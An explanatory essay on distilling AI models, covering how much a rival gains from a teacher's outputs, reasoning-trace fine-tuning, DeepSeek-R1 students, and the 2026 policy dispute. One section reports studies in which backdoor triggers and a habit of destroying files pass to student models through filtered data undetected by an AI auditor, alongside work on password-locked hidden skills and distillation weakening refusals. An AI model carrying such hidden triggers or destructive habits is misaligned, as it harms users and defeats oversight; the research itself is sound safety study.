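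A rival that trains its own model on Claude's or GPT's text lacks both shared weights and the full probabilities, so its model probably learns little this way. It learns more when both companies build on the same open model, which is common. DeepSeek, for example, distilled R1 into versions of Qwen and Meta's Llama. A developer that shows the outputs of its fine-tuned Qwen to a rival that also builds on Qwen may be passing on habits that nobody could spot in the transcript.

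### Exam knowledge, hidden triggers and bad habits

Two studies from 2026 tested which hidden properties pass from teacher to student. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (October 2026), Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues gave each teacher one of two hidden properties. They trained some teachers on the questions of a benchmark, either GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, or the easier ARC-Challenge. They gave others a backdoor, a rule that made them refuse any request containing a trigger phrase. Students from the Qwen and Gemma families then learned to copy either the teacher's text or its probabilities on 3,000 number lists or 3,000 ordinary questions.

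On GPQA, students trained only on number lists gained 3.2 points on average, and those trained on ordinary answers gained 4.8. The number-list gain is about six of the test's 198 questions. For the smallest Qwen model, a control student whose teacher had never trained on GPQA gained four questions from number lists, while the student of the GPQA-trained teacher gained seven. Most of these experiments were single training runs, so the three-question difference could easily be luck.

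The evidence from ARC-Challenge is better, because the teacher trained on one set of questions and the students were tested on another. The same small Qwen model rose from 50.0% to 56.3% after training on number lists alone, while its control fell to 47.4%. The Gemma students' scores hardly changed, perhaps because they were already good at the test.

The results were different for the backdoor, which made the teachers refuse 98.5% to 100% of requests that contained the trigger. Students that copied the teachers' text refused 1.7% of these requests, slightly fewer than untrained models did. Students that copied the teachers' probabilities refused 20% on average. The rate reached 85.5% in one case, where the trigger was a combination of common words that also appear in ordinary questions. A habit that shows up only when a trigger is present leaves almost no trace in text written without the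 trigger, but it can leave one in the probabilities.

The other study, *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026), first published in April, is about agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. The researchers trained a Llama teacher on 150 tasks where deleting something was the right move. They then had it write 400 short plans for tasks that gave no reason to delete anything, and discarded every plan that contained words such as "delete", "remove" or "wipe". On average 145 plans survived, about 1,600 words in all. The researchers trained a copy of the original Llama model on these plans, then gave it 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which it could either destroy something or choose a milder action.

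The student chose destruction first in 35.5% of 1,500 trials, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. The three training runs gave 59.8%, 37.8% and 8.8%, so the average is rough. Some of the rise came from the format of the plans, which taught the student to act at once instead of investigating. A control student, whose teacher had learned the same tasks with reversible actions instead of deletion, reached 6.9%. Dang and colleagues then let the agents look around first and ran their commands. In that test, 33.9% of the student's attempts permanently destroyed something, compared with 11.2% for this control and 6.4% for the untrained model. An AI auditor that read the filtered plans removed one in 1,200, and the effect did not shrink. The habit also passed from Llama to Qwen, but the average rose only from 16.2% to 25.5%, and one of the three runs fell below the starting point.

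Those 1,600 words are about half a percent of the text in the 20-task test, though the student was trained on them four times. Its scores on general knowledge and school maths barely moved. Changing which actions a model prefers, among those it can already take, seems to need far less data than teaching it to do something new.

### Do distilled models lose the teacher's safeguards?

Critics of distillation by outsiders often argue that the student gets the teacher's skill without its safeguards, such as its refusal to help make weapons. This is probably true of a student trained on ordinary transcripts, and the backdoor results suggest why. Like a backdoor, a refusal appears only on certain requests, so a thousand transcripts of hard mathematics would contain almost no sign of it. In Dang and colleagues' study, too, a teacher that learned to destroy things only after a trigger phrase passed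 none of this on, though the teacher had learned the rule poorly. A rival that did find refusals in its data could delete them. Some safeguards are also separate filters that the provider runs on requests and replies, so copying the model does not copy them.

*DART* (2026) describes training a student model to judge when a question calls for treating demographic groups differently. The student learned the teacher's reasoning but not the unstated limits that kept the teacher's answers safe. After a further round of auditing and repair, the student was more accurate than the original model (69% against 39%) and less toxic.

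Much of the other evidence concerns students that lose their own safeguards. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), distillation on harmless tasks made students that already had safety training more willing to comply with harmful requests. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), even students trained on a teacher's safe refusals became easier to jailbreak. One explanation the paper offers is that the student sees only the refusal, not the complicated process inside the teacher that produced it.

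The claim is too strong as a general rule, though. Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher to prefer reversible actions, and its student chose them in 82.7% of trials where deletion was the correct move, against 1.0% for the untrained model. That may be imitation, since the filter did not remove reversible actions from the plans, but it means a student can pick up a cautious habit as easily as a reckless one if the text is full of it. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reported mixed results. In one test of extracting private information, a student of a reasoning model leaked it 50% of the time, against 97% for an ordinary instruction-trained model, but the student declined only 8% of questions about events after its training data ended.

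A developer can also deliberately make its student safe. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that refused nearly everything, including harmless requests, yet its student learned the safety behaviour without refusing harmless requests. Shubham and colleagues repaired small distilled models after distillation, improving their scores for truthfulness and ethics by up to 8.6% with little loss of language ability. They did not publish the teachers' scores, so we can't tell from their figures how much the students had lost. Even so, if a rival trains a model on a demonstration, the model's safeguards will depend mainly on how much work the rival puts into them.

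## Teaching a skill and bringing out one already there

How much a student model gains from a demonstration depends on what it could already nearly do. A worked solution to a hard geometry problem can teach the student a theorem that was missing from its training data. If the theorem appeared thousands of times in pre-training but the student tends to jump straight to an answer, the solution may only teach it to write out its steps and check them. In that case the student already had a latent capability, and bringing one out usually takes far fewer examples than teaching the skill from nothing. A developer estimating how much a rival could gain from 20 or 50 answers therefore has to consider what the rival's model can already nearly do.

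Under the definitions in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024), a model exhibits a capability if it gives good responses across a representative set of inputs, and possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make the model exhibit it. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the skill itself. For example, asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French-English dictionary into the prompt is not.

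Their definition leaves out skills that appear only after fine-tuning, but a rival can fine-tune its own model, so latent capability here includes whatever light training brings out. This blurs the line between bringing out a skill and teaching one, because enough training examples can teach a skill, much as a dictionary can teach vocabulary. The measure from Vergara-Browne and colleagues, the length of the shortest program that gets a model to a given score, at least makes the distinction a matter of degree.

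### The imitation models of 2023

The first wave of distillation from ChatGPT and related models seemed to show that a few examples were enough. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 instructions with answers generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. In a preliminary test on single requests, the resulting model behaved much like text-davinci-003, and they estimated that reproducing it would cost under $600. Even so, Stanford CRFM (2023), the research centre that published the model, said an academic team needed two things, a strong pretrained model and good example answers. Other imitations followed, including Vicuna, whose developers claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

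In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims by building their own imitations. They fine-tuned base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on between 0.3 and 150 million tokens of data, mostly conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

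The benchmarks gave a very different result. On Natural Questions, a test of short facts of the kind found on Wikipedia, ChatGPT scored 31%. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 17% before training on the conversations and 10% afterwards, and the 13-billion version fell from 20% to 15%. Scores on a broad multiple-choice exam and a coding test didn't improve either, and adding more conversations didn't help.

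The imitation models had copied ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the model trained on the most imitation data also did so 81% of the time, compared with 13% for LLaMA without imitation training and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, the best imitation model used the same format as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but got the differences wrong. Crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily miss such errors.

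Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets its knowledge from pre-training, and that fine-tuning mostly helps it extract what it already knows. They added that training a model on facts it lacks may teach it to guess. A transcript of the 20-task test would have taught their student models little, since the models didn't learn ChatGPT's facts even from their largest training set, which was 375 times as big.

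Narrow imitation worked better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions. After training on these, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 22%, closing about a third of its gap to ChatGPT, and the 13-billion-parameter model scored 27%, closing nearly two thirds. The training questions were similar to the test questions but not the same, so much of the gain probably came from better use of facts the models already had. That would also explain why the larger model gained more.

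The imitation models also learned some of ChatGPT's caution. The more of its conversations they trained on, the less toxic their text was. Ordinary chat, unlike mathematics transcripts, contains many refusals to learn from.

### A thousand reasoning traces

By early 2025 researchers had much stronger open models to start from and a new kind of training text, the reasoning trace. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, more than half of them in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They picked 1,000 of these examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them, which took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

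Before training, the Qwen model solved 8 of the 30 problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. Afterwards it solved 15. Its score on 500 other competition problems rose from 84.0% to 92.6%, and on GPQA from 49.0% to 56.6%. When the researchers also made it reason for longer, by adding the word "Wait" whenever it tried to stop, it solved 17 of the AIME problems, compared with 18 for Gemini, the teacher.

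Only 53.6% of the 1,000 traces reached a correct answer, which suggests that the student learned a way of working more than results. Muennighoff and colleagues think that the model could already reason, because pre-training had exposed it to a great deal of reasoning, and that their fine-tuning "just activates it". *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) repeats this view but relies on the same experiment. Repeated attempts were not enough to bring out the ability. Muennighoff's team gave the Qwen model without the fine-tuning up to 64 attempts at each question and took the most common answer, and it still did not catch up.

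Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, reached a similar result with 817 mathematics problems and carefully chosen solutions, some from human experts and some from reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. After this training, the same Qwen model scored 57.1% on the AIME and 94.8% on the 500 competition problems. Its gains in other subjects are the best evidence that the training brought out existing knowledge. Its GPQA score rose from 48.0% to 66.7%, and 817 mathematics problems can't have taught it much biology or chemistry. It also improved on school exams in Chinese, although none of the training problems were in Chinese.

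Ye and colleagues then trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 examples. This older model has the same architecture and number of parameters, but its pre-training included less mathematics and code, and of lower quality. After training, it scored 10.0% on the AIME and about 60% on the competition problems. They take this as proof that pre-training decides how much a few examples can do. It is good evidence, though the comparison is between final scores, and the older model presumably started lower too. The result establishes that these examples could not make up for the missing knowledge.

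The examples have to contain full working. Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to 500 of their problems into five levels of quality, from bare lists of steps to careful explanations that checked themselves, and trained a model on each level. Models trained on the barest solutions wrote 230 tokens per answer on average, while those trained on the best wrote 5,290 and scored about 15 points higher on the AIME. Hard problems also help. When R1 solved three sets of 500 problems, the student trained on the hardest set scored 51.5% on the AIME, 16 points higher than one trained on easier problems.

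These results are uncertain. Muennighoff and colleagues measured 26.7% on the AIME for the Qwen model before fine-tuning, while Ye and colleagues measured 16.5%, partly because they ran the test differently. The test has only 30 problems, so each one is worth more than three percentage points. The 2024 exam also took place months before Qwen2.5 came out, so its problems may have been in the pre-training data. If they were, some of what fine-tuning brought out was memory of those problems.

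A student model can keep improving beyond a thousand examples. Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on all 59,000 traces solved only one more AIME problem than training on the chosen 1,000. But Guha and colleagues found that a smaller model's scores rose strongly up to 31,600 examples, and a model that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples, the same size as Muennighoff and colleagues' model, scored 72.6% on the AIME. A small set seems to bring a large early gain, and further gains take much more data.

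The choice of examples also mattered. A random 1,000 from the same pool took the student to 36.7%, and 1,000 picked only for variety left it at 26.7%, no better than before. Muennighoff and colleagues chose their examples from a large pool, but mostly by question. They dropped any question that one of two Qwen models could already solve, then chose from the rest across 50 fields. They needed the teacher's output only to favour longer traces. A rival can do most of this selection before it queries the teacher, so showing only a few answers protects a developer less than the size of the pool might suggest.

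### Unlocking a hidden skill

It is hard to know what skills an ordinary model has but doesn't show, so Greenblatt and colleagues hid skills on purpose. They took models of about 7 billion parameters that were good at a task and trained each to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the skill without the password by fine-tuning on a few good answers. For coding and mathematics, GPT-4 wrote these answers, which made the fine-tuning a very small case of distillation.

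On tasks with long answers, training repeatedly on a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. A multiple-choice exam required a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer carries far less information than a page of code. Examples from one branch of mathematics unlocked the others. When the researchers had locked a model on both coding and mathematics, examples from one helped recover both.

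Even the 20-task test provides many times the single answer that was often enough to bring out the locked skill. That would be alarming for anyone planning a demonstration if naturally hidden abilities were as easy to bring out, but Greenblatt and colleagues point out that they may be much harder. The researchers had built these models to have the skill, and had trained most of them to do the task especially well just before locking them. In a toy task, small models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples as models that received it later.

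The experiments also suggest that the rival may not need the strong model. Training on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised the locked models above Llama's own level, though often well short of their full ability. In other experiments, the researchers supplied no good answers and only marked each attempt right or wrong. In one method, they had the locked model write 640 solutions, trained it on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the coding skill but did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a 1-billion-parameter model that hardly ever solved a problem, so there were few correct solutions to train on.

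### Reasoning without a teacher's traces

DeepSeek did something similar with an ordinary model and on a far larger scale. It made R1-Zero by taking DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pre-trained, and training it with reinforcement learning and no example answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company used a short template to instruct the model to reason before answering, and a program rewarded correct results in the right format. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each. Over 10,400 steps, that comes to about 5.3 million attempts at roughly 208,000 different questions.

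The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became longer, and it began to recheck its steps and try other approaches, habits that Muennighoff and colleagues had taught their model with Gemini's traces. So a developer with a strong base model can get a reasoning model without a teacher's reasoning if it has questions with answers it can check and a lot of computing power.

R1-Zero is less clear evidence of whether the skill was new. The base model already solved about one AIME problem in six, so reinforcement learning had successes to reinforce. Ye and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is simply a compute-intensive way to search for reasoning that activates what the model already has. But R1-Zero's training involved 5.3 million attempts, and practice on that scale may well have built abilities that no small set of examples could have brought out. R1-Zero might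 also have had some indirect help from teacher models, since much of the recent web consists of other models' output and a base model's training data usually includes some of it.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without example answers, and its output mixed languages and was hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek first collected thousands of example answers with a more conversational style of reasoning, then began reinforcement learning. It evidently found the examples useful even though it knew how to train a reasoning model without them.

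Reinforcement learning may not need hundreds of thousands of questions either. *LIMR* (2025) found that 1,389 well-chosen problems trained a model as well as the full set of 8,523 they came from. It also found that reinforcement learning can work particularly well for smaller models with little data. If Gudibande and colleagues are right, such models gain the least from a stronger model's text.

### Fifty solved problems

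Suppose two rivals watch the same model solve 50 hard mathematics problems, and both receive the full working. One has a strong base model and the other a weak one. To see what each might gain, imagine that every problem in this field turns on one of 2,000 techniques, all equally common, and that a model solves a problem only if it knows the technique and also works carefully enough to apply it. Its score is then

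score = k × u

where k is the share of techniques it knows and u is the chance that it uses one it knows. The strong model knows 1,600 techniques and the weak one 200. Both start with u at one third, because neither has learned to reason at length, and training on the transcripts raises u to two thirds. Each model also learns every new technique it sees. If the 50 problems use 50 different techniques, the strong model will on average already know 40 of them and the weak one 5.

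| | Strong base model | Weak base model |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques known before | 1,600 | 200 |
| Score before | 26.7% | 3.3% |
| Techniques known after | 1,610 | 245 |
| Score after | 53.7% | 8.2% |
| Score after if only k changes | 26.8% | 4.1% |

The numbers are invented, with u chosen so that the strong rival's gain resembles the one in *s1*. The strong rival learns almost nothing new but gains 27 points, while the weak rival learns more than four times as many new techniques and gains 5. Both get most of their gain from the change in u, which multiplies whatever the model already knew.

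The table probably overstates the weak rival's gains. It assumes that one worked example is enough to learn a technique, and that a model with little knowledge becomes careful as easily as a knowledgeable one. Judging by the 2023 imitations, a weak model would more likely learn to write long answers full of "wait" and "let me check" without getting many more of them right. A person reading those answers might think the model had improved a great deal.

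For the strong rival, the doubtful assumption is that 50 examples are enough to change u so much. One example was enough for the locked models, whose hidden skill was easy to bring out. The smallest sets that gave ordinary models a large gain had 500 to 1,000 examples, and these experiments didn't cover the range that includes 50.

The strong rival can also raise u by paying mathematicians to write 50 solutions, downloading public traces such as those of OpenThoughts 3, or letting its model practise as DeepSeek did. It could therefore have gained much of the 27 points on its own, and step (4) of the argument concerns only the gain beyond that. If its model already reasons at length, u is already high and the transcripts add very little.

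Fifty answers could therefore matter a lot only in the fairly narrow case where the rival's model has the knowledge, nobody has yet got it to use that knowledge, and no public examples exist. Long reasoning in mathematics was in roughly that position in late 2024. Such a case is now most likely in a field where one developer has recently pulled ahead. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026), Lambert cites CritPt, a physics benchmark on which he says American labs are far ahead. He thinks a rival entering such a field would gain from an initial set of a leading model's answers. But he puts the usual size of fine-tuning sets at around a million prompts, and describes this stage as the start of a long process of filtering, further data generation and reinforcement learning. He also reports that the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

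A developer can test which case applies if its rival publishes model weights, as DeepSeek and Alibaba do. Before the demonstration, it can run a small experiment on the rival's open model, training one copy on 50 of its own model's answers to similar problems and another on 50 solutions from a public model. If both copies improve equally, the demonstration would give the rival little that it couldn't already download. The rival may also have a better private model. The test will probably overstate the rival's gain if that model already reasons well, and understate it if the model knows more but hasn't been trained to reason.

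## How much capability distillation adds

An experiment with two copies of a model measures something that a before-and-after score can't. Suppose a student scores 20% on an exam, trains on a teacher's answers and then scores 60%. Without the teacher, its developer would have spent the same money and chips on something else, and might have reached 45%. The teacher's answers then added 15 points rather than 40. In general,

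gain = S(B, with the teacher's outputs) − S(B, without them)

where B is the developer's budget and S is the best score it can reach on that budget. This difference is the transfer, the part of the improvement that the teacher's outputs caused. The better the developer's other options, such as practice, paid experts and public reasoning traces, the smaller the transfer. The difference can also show up as time or computing power, since a teacher may help a developer reach the same score six months earlier or with half the chips.

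Outsiders can't run this experiment on a leading Chinese model, and even its developer would struggle to train a copy that had learned nothing from the teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some web pages in DeepSeek's pre-training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have acquired knowledge from them indirectly. The measured gain also depends on the stage of training, since a gain that looks large just after fine-tuning may shrink or grow after reinforcement learning.

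The available measurements therefore come from smaller open models, mostly in mathematics and science.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

Epoch AI compared the scores of R1 and the Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from it. AIME is the 2024 competition, and MATH is the set of 500 competition problems.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
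| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The Frontier Model Forum describes distillation as moving skills into small models "with minimal performance loss". That is nearly true on MATH, where even the smallest student model solves 84% of the problems. But on GPQA the same model scores 33.8%, while guessing would score 25%.

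The active parameters in the table are those a model uses for each token. R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, while the Qwen students use all of theirs. The largest Qwen student therefore does nearly as much computing per token as R1 but has about a twentieth as many parameters in which to store facts. This may be why it comes close to R1 on MATH but falls nine points short on GPQA, which depends more on knowledge. A 70-billion-parameter Llama student, which Epoch AI left out, scored 65.2% on GPQA, better than the largest Qwen student, and 70.0% on the AIME, slightly worse.

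DeepSeek's paper describes this as ordinary supervised fine-tuning on R1's text, although Epoch AI says in a footnote that it was distillation in the 2015 sense, with access to R1's full token probabilities. Fine-tuning on text makes the table more relevant to outsiders, who can get text but not probabilities. The case still favours the student because the text included R1's full reasoning traces.

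### The same model without the teacher

Epoch AI's table doesn't show what the students would have scored without R1. Two sets of experiments provide most of that information for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. DeepSeek trained the base model with reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports how the base model performed without further training and after fine-tuning on just 920 answers from R1.

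| Training of the Qwen2.5-32B base model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8% | 70.1% | 34.9% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| 920 answers from R1 | 61.2% | 93.8% | 60.0% |
| 800,000 examples made with R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

Training on the full R1 set added 56 points on the AIME and 27 on GPQA compared with the untrained model, but only 26 and 7 compared with the model trained by reinforcement learning alone. Reinforcement learning therefore supplied a little over half of the AIME improvement and about three quarters of the GPQA improvement. The two teams tested their models with different settings, so differences of a few points are not meaningful, but comparing with the untrained model still overstates the transfer by a factor of two to four on these exams.

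The remaining gain is considerable. DeepSeek concluded that a small model trained by large-scale reinforcement learning needs enormous computing power and may still fall short of a distilled one. Hu and colleagues found a similar shortfall in three other teams' models, which had started from this Qwen base and been trained by reinforcement learning on 8,000 to 57,000 problems. The best of them scored 50.6% on the AIME, more than ten percentage points below the student trained on 920 examples.

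A demonstration that tested 50 skills with 20 tasks each would produce about as many answers as those 920 examples. Hu and colleagues took every AIME problem from 1983 to 2023, had R1 answer each once, and kept all the answers, including the 15% or so that were wrong. Training on them gave the student four fifths of the AIME improvement that 800,000 examples gave. On the 2025 AIME, the student solved 50.0% of the problems, against 8.3% for the base model. Qwen2.5 came out before that exam, so it can't have memorised the problems, a concern with the 2024 results. On the Harvard-MIT tournament of February 2025, the base model scored 1.9% and the student 34.6%.

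But the base model in this experiment had never learned to reason at length, unlike a leading lab's model in late 2026. For a lab with its own reinforcement learning, the second row of the table is the fairer starting point, and the gain from the 920 answers is then 14 points on the AIME and 5 on GPQA. Reinforcement learning methods were also immature in 2025, so a better method would leave a smaller difference.

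The comparison also depends on the student's size. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters and got no meaningful improvement on the AIME. The models repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. It later tried a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that specialised in mathematics, which reached 22.3%, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-trained version. DeepSeek chose that model because it came out before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, so its training data couldn't have contained reasoning traces. Its score was still far below the 55.5% of the 7-billion-parameter student in Epoch AI's table. By contrast, R1-Zero, which has 671 billion parameters, reached 77.9% with reinforcement learning alone, more than any distilled student. This evidence suggests that a teacher adds most to small models, but the rivals that worry American companies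 train large ones.

### When practice beats copying

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, September 2026) seems to contradict these results. The researchers trained a range of small models on the same questions, either by copying a teacher's worked answers or by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning worked better in almost every case, and copying followed by reinforcement learning worked better than either method alone.

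The choice of teacher probably explains most of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues used R1, a far stronger model than their student. In most of the runs by Javaheri and colleagues, the teacher was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, so a student trained the same way might catch up with it. Distillation adds little beyond reinforcement learning when the teacher is only slightly ahead. Javaheri and colleagues also used three test sets that were easier than the AIME.

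Javaheri and colleagues' finding about the combined method is more relevant to rivals, which can use both copying and reinforcement learning. The researchers also measured how often a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. Copying raised this rate more than reinforcement learning did when k was large, but reinforcement learning raised first-attempt success more. Copying seems to widen the range of problems a student model can sometimes solve, and reinforcement learning then seems to make it solve them reliably.

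The order probably matters because a student learns from reinforcement learning only on problems it sometimes solves. Suppose the student makes 16 attempts at each problem. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, and the student learns nothing from that problem. A student that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in 16. If copying a teacher raises its rate to one in 20, that chance becomes 56%. To get the same chance without the teacher, the student would need about 820 attempts, or roughly 50 times the computing power for that problem. If the student already solves a problem 30% of the time, 16 attempts nearly always include a success, so it doesn't need the teacher's help.

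A teacher's text therefore helps most on problems barely within the student's reach, and it mainly replaces computing power. The experiments by Javaheri and colleagues don't settle how much, because they covered only mathematics and the models that got both kinds of training had at most 3 billion parameters. Javaheri and colleagues cite larger projects that also used both, including DeepSeek's.

### What a bigger budget does to the gain

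The largest controlled study of students with and without a teacher concerns pre-training. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, most of them at Apple, trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. Some students learned from ordinary text and others from a teacher's full probabilities for the same kind of text. The measure was cross-entropy loss, the average penalty for giving the real next token a low probability, so lower is better. In outline, their formula for a distilled student's loss is

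L_S = L_T + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

Here L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the student's size, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and A, B, α, β and γ are constants fitted to the experiments. The term in brackets shrinks as the student gets bigger or sees more tokens, so a large student with plenty of data ends up about as good as its teacher. The factor g grows as the teacher improves. A better teacher lowers the first term but is harder to imitate, and past some point further improvement in the teacher makes the student worse, which the researchers call the capacity gap.

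One study compared distilled students with students of the same size trained on ordinary text. The distilled students did better when the number of tokens was modest. With enough tokens or computing power, ordinary training always caught up and then did better, because a student trained on ordinary text can keep improving until its own size limits it, while a distilled student is limited by its teacher. Ordinary training needed more tokens or computing power to catch up when the student was larger. Distillation made sense only when the teacher already existed or would have other uses; otherwise, it was better to train the student directly.

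A rival that buys answers from an API is in the favourable position because someone else has paid to train the teacher. The law otherwise fits that rival poorly, because it assumes access to the teacher's full probabilities, covers the pre-training stage, and predicts loss rather than success at tasks. A teacher probably still helps a developer most when the developer is short of data or chips.

### Several times less computing power

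In April 2026, Epoch AI tried to express the gain as computing power saved, to find out whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could keep up by training on the leaders' outputs. Distilling R1 into Qwen models reduced the pre-training compute needed by a factor of hundreds or more ("multiple orders of magnitude") when judged by MATH scores, but by only several times when judged by GPQA. The large difference made Epoch AI suspicious of relying on single benchmarks.

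Epoch AI then looked for cases where a smaller or cheaper model kept about 95% of the original's performance across many tasks, and found only rough examples. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one of several changes, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Judging by their speed, OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI tentatively concluded that distillation can cut compute several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

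Epoch AI attached four caveats to this:

- Smaller students keep less, and it would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities.
- Developers may tune distilled models to particular benchmarks. OpenAI's mini models often do worse when a task requires recalling many facts.
- The leading companies can keep their best models to themselves or sell them only to chosen customers.
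- Distillation can't fully replace reinforcement learning, so a company that relies on a teacher still needs its own training environments and the chips to run them.

The estimate also measures the savings from R1 in pre-training compute, but a developer without a teacher would more likely turn to reinforcement learning than to a much longer pre-training run. Compared with reinforcement learning, as in the 32-billion-parameter experiments, the saving would be smaller. The estimate seems to be an upper bound for a developer that does its own reinforcement learning well, and a fair guess for one that doesn't.

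### One exam or many

Distillation gave the same students different savings on MATH and GPQA, and its benefit also varied by benchmark in smaller experiments. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on traces from GPT, Claude and Gemini models. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, this raised the model's score from under 1% to 52–55%, while a copy trained only on questions and answers reached 3%. On the harder MATH problems, the copies trained on traces scored 12.1% to 16.3%, compared with 11.3% for the copy trained without them.

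Distillation produced a very large gain on the school problems, probably because the student learned to write out its steps, not because it learned the arithmetic. A model of this size that gets fewer than one in a hundred of these problems right probably already has the skill but isn't showing its work. Worked solutions from a textbook or a free model might have helped as much, but the experiment didn't test this. On the harder problems, where the student may have lacked the skill, training on a leading model's traces added between one and five points.

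*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that readers infer too much when a student scores close to its teacher on the main benchmark, which is the result that papers on distillation usually report. The teacher has many abilities that the benchmark doesn't measure, and a matching score is no evidence that the student kept them if they don't appear in the outputs it learned from or nobody tests for them. The crowd workers who rated the 2023 imitations of ChatGPT nearly as good as the original also inferred too much. The vote between GPT-5 and its mini version may hide a similar gap in ability, since most people's questions don't require the larger model's knowledge.

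A rival that cares about one skill, such as finding software vulnerabilities, may get most of what it wants from a narrow set of answers. A rival that wants to match a competitor's model in general needs outputs on everything and a student model large enough to retain what it learns.

### The 2026 disagreement

CNAS thinks Chinese developers gain a lot from distillation. Lambert and Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra who responded to such claims on his blog in June 2026, think those gains are exaggerated. Each side has a stake in the question, as CNAS wants the US government to act against distillation, Lambert builds open models with data from teacher models, and Millidge writes that Zyphra also distils.

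CNAS's main argument, that these firms wouldn't distil if it weren't worthwhile, depends on how much they spent. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax, the largest user among the three firms Anthropic first accused, may have collected 100 billion tokens. Even at the $60 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for o1, that would cost $6 million, plus the trouble of hiding the accounts. CNAS itself describes training runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A company would sensibly spend $6 million on a fairly small improvement, so the firms' decision to distil is compatible with either a small or a large gain.

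CNAS also cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", which CNAS reads as a reference to distillation. It also cites Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance engineer, who appeared to confirm in an interview that distillation is widespread. Lambert wouldn't dispute that, since he calls synthetic data arguably the most useful method in an AI researcher's daily work. The quotations are good evidence that Chinese labs distil, but only weak evidence of how far behind they would be without distillation.

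CNAS's point about data is stronger. American labs buy expert solutions and training environments from specialist firms, and China has few such firms, so Chinese labs may depend on American models for that material. The newsletter Interconnected (a different publication from Lambert's Interconnects) reports the same shortage after its author visited most of the leading Chinese labs. One team had tried local data vendors and found the quality too poor to be worth the time. But the author concludes that losing access to American models would be "a temporary setback", because selling data is a low-margin business that is easy to enter, and Chinese firms would soon supply it if labs needed it. Millidge agrees that China has plenty of experts who could write solutions, and thinks labs distil because a model is much cheaper and less trouble than a workforce. If so, distillation saves Chinese labs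 roughly the time and money it would take to build a data industry. Nobody in the dispute has estimated how long that would take.

Finally, CNAS argues that gains compound from one training stage to the next. Experiments by Javaheri and colleagues support this on a small scale, since a student model that first copied a teacher was still ahead after reinforcement learning.

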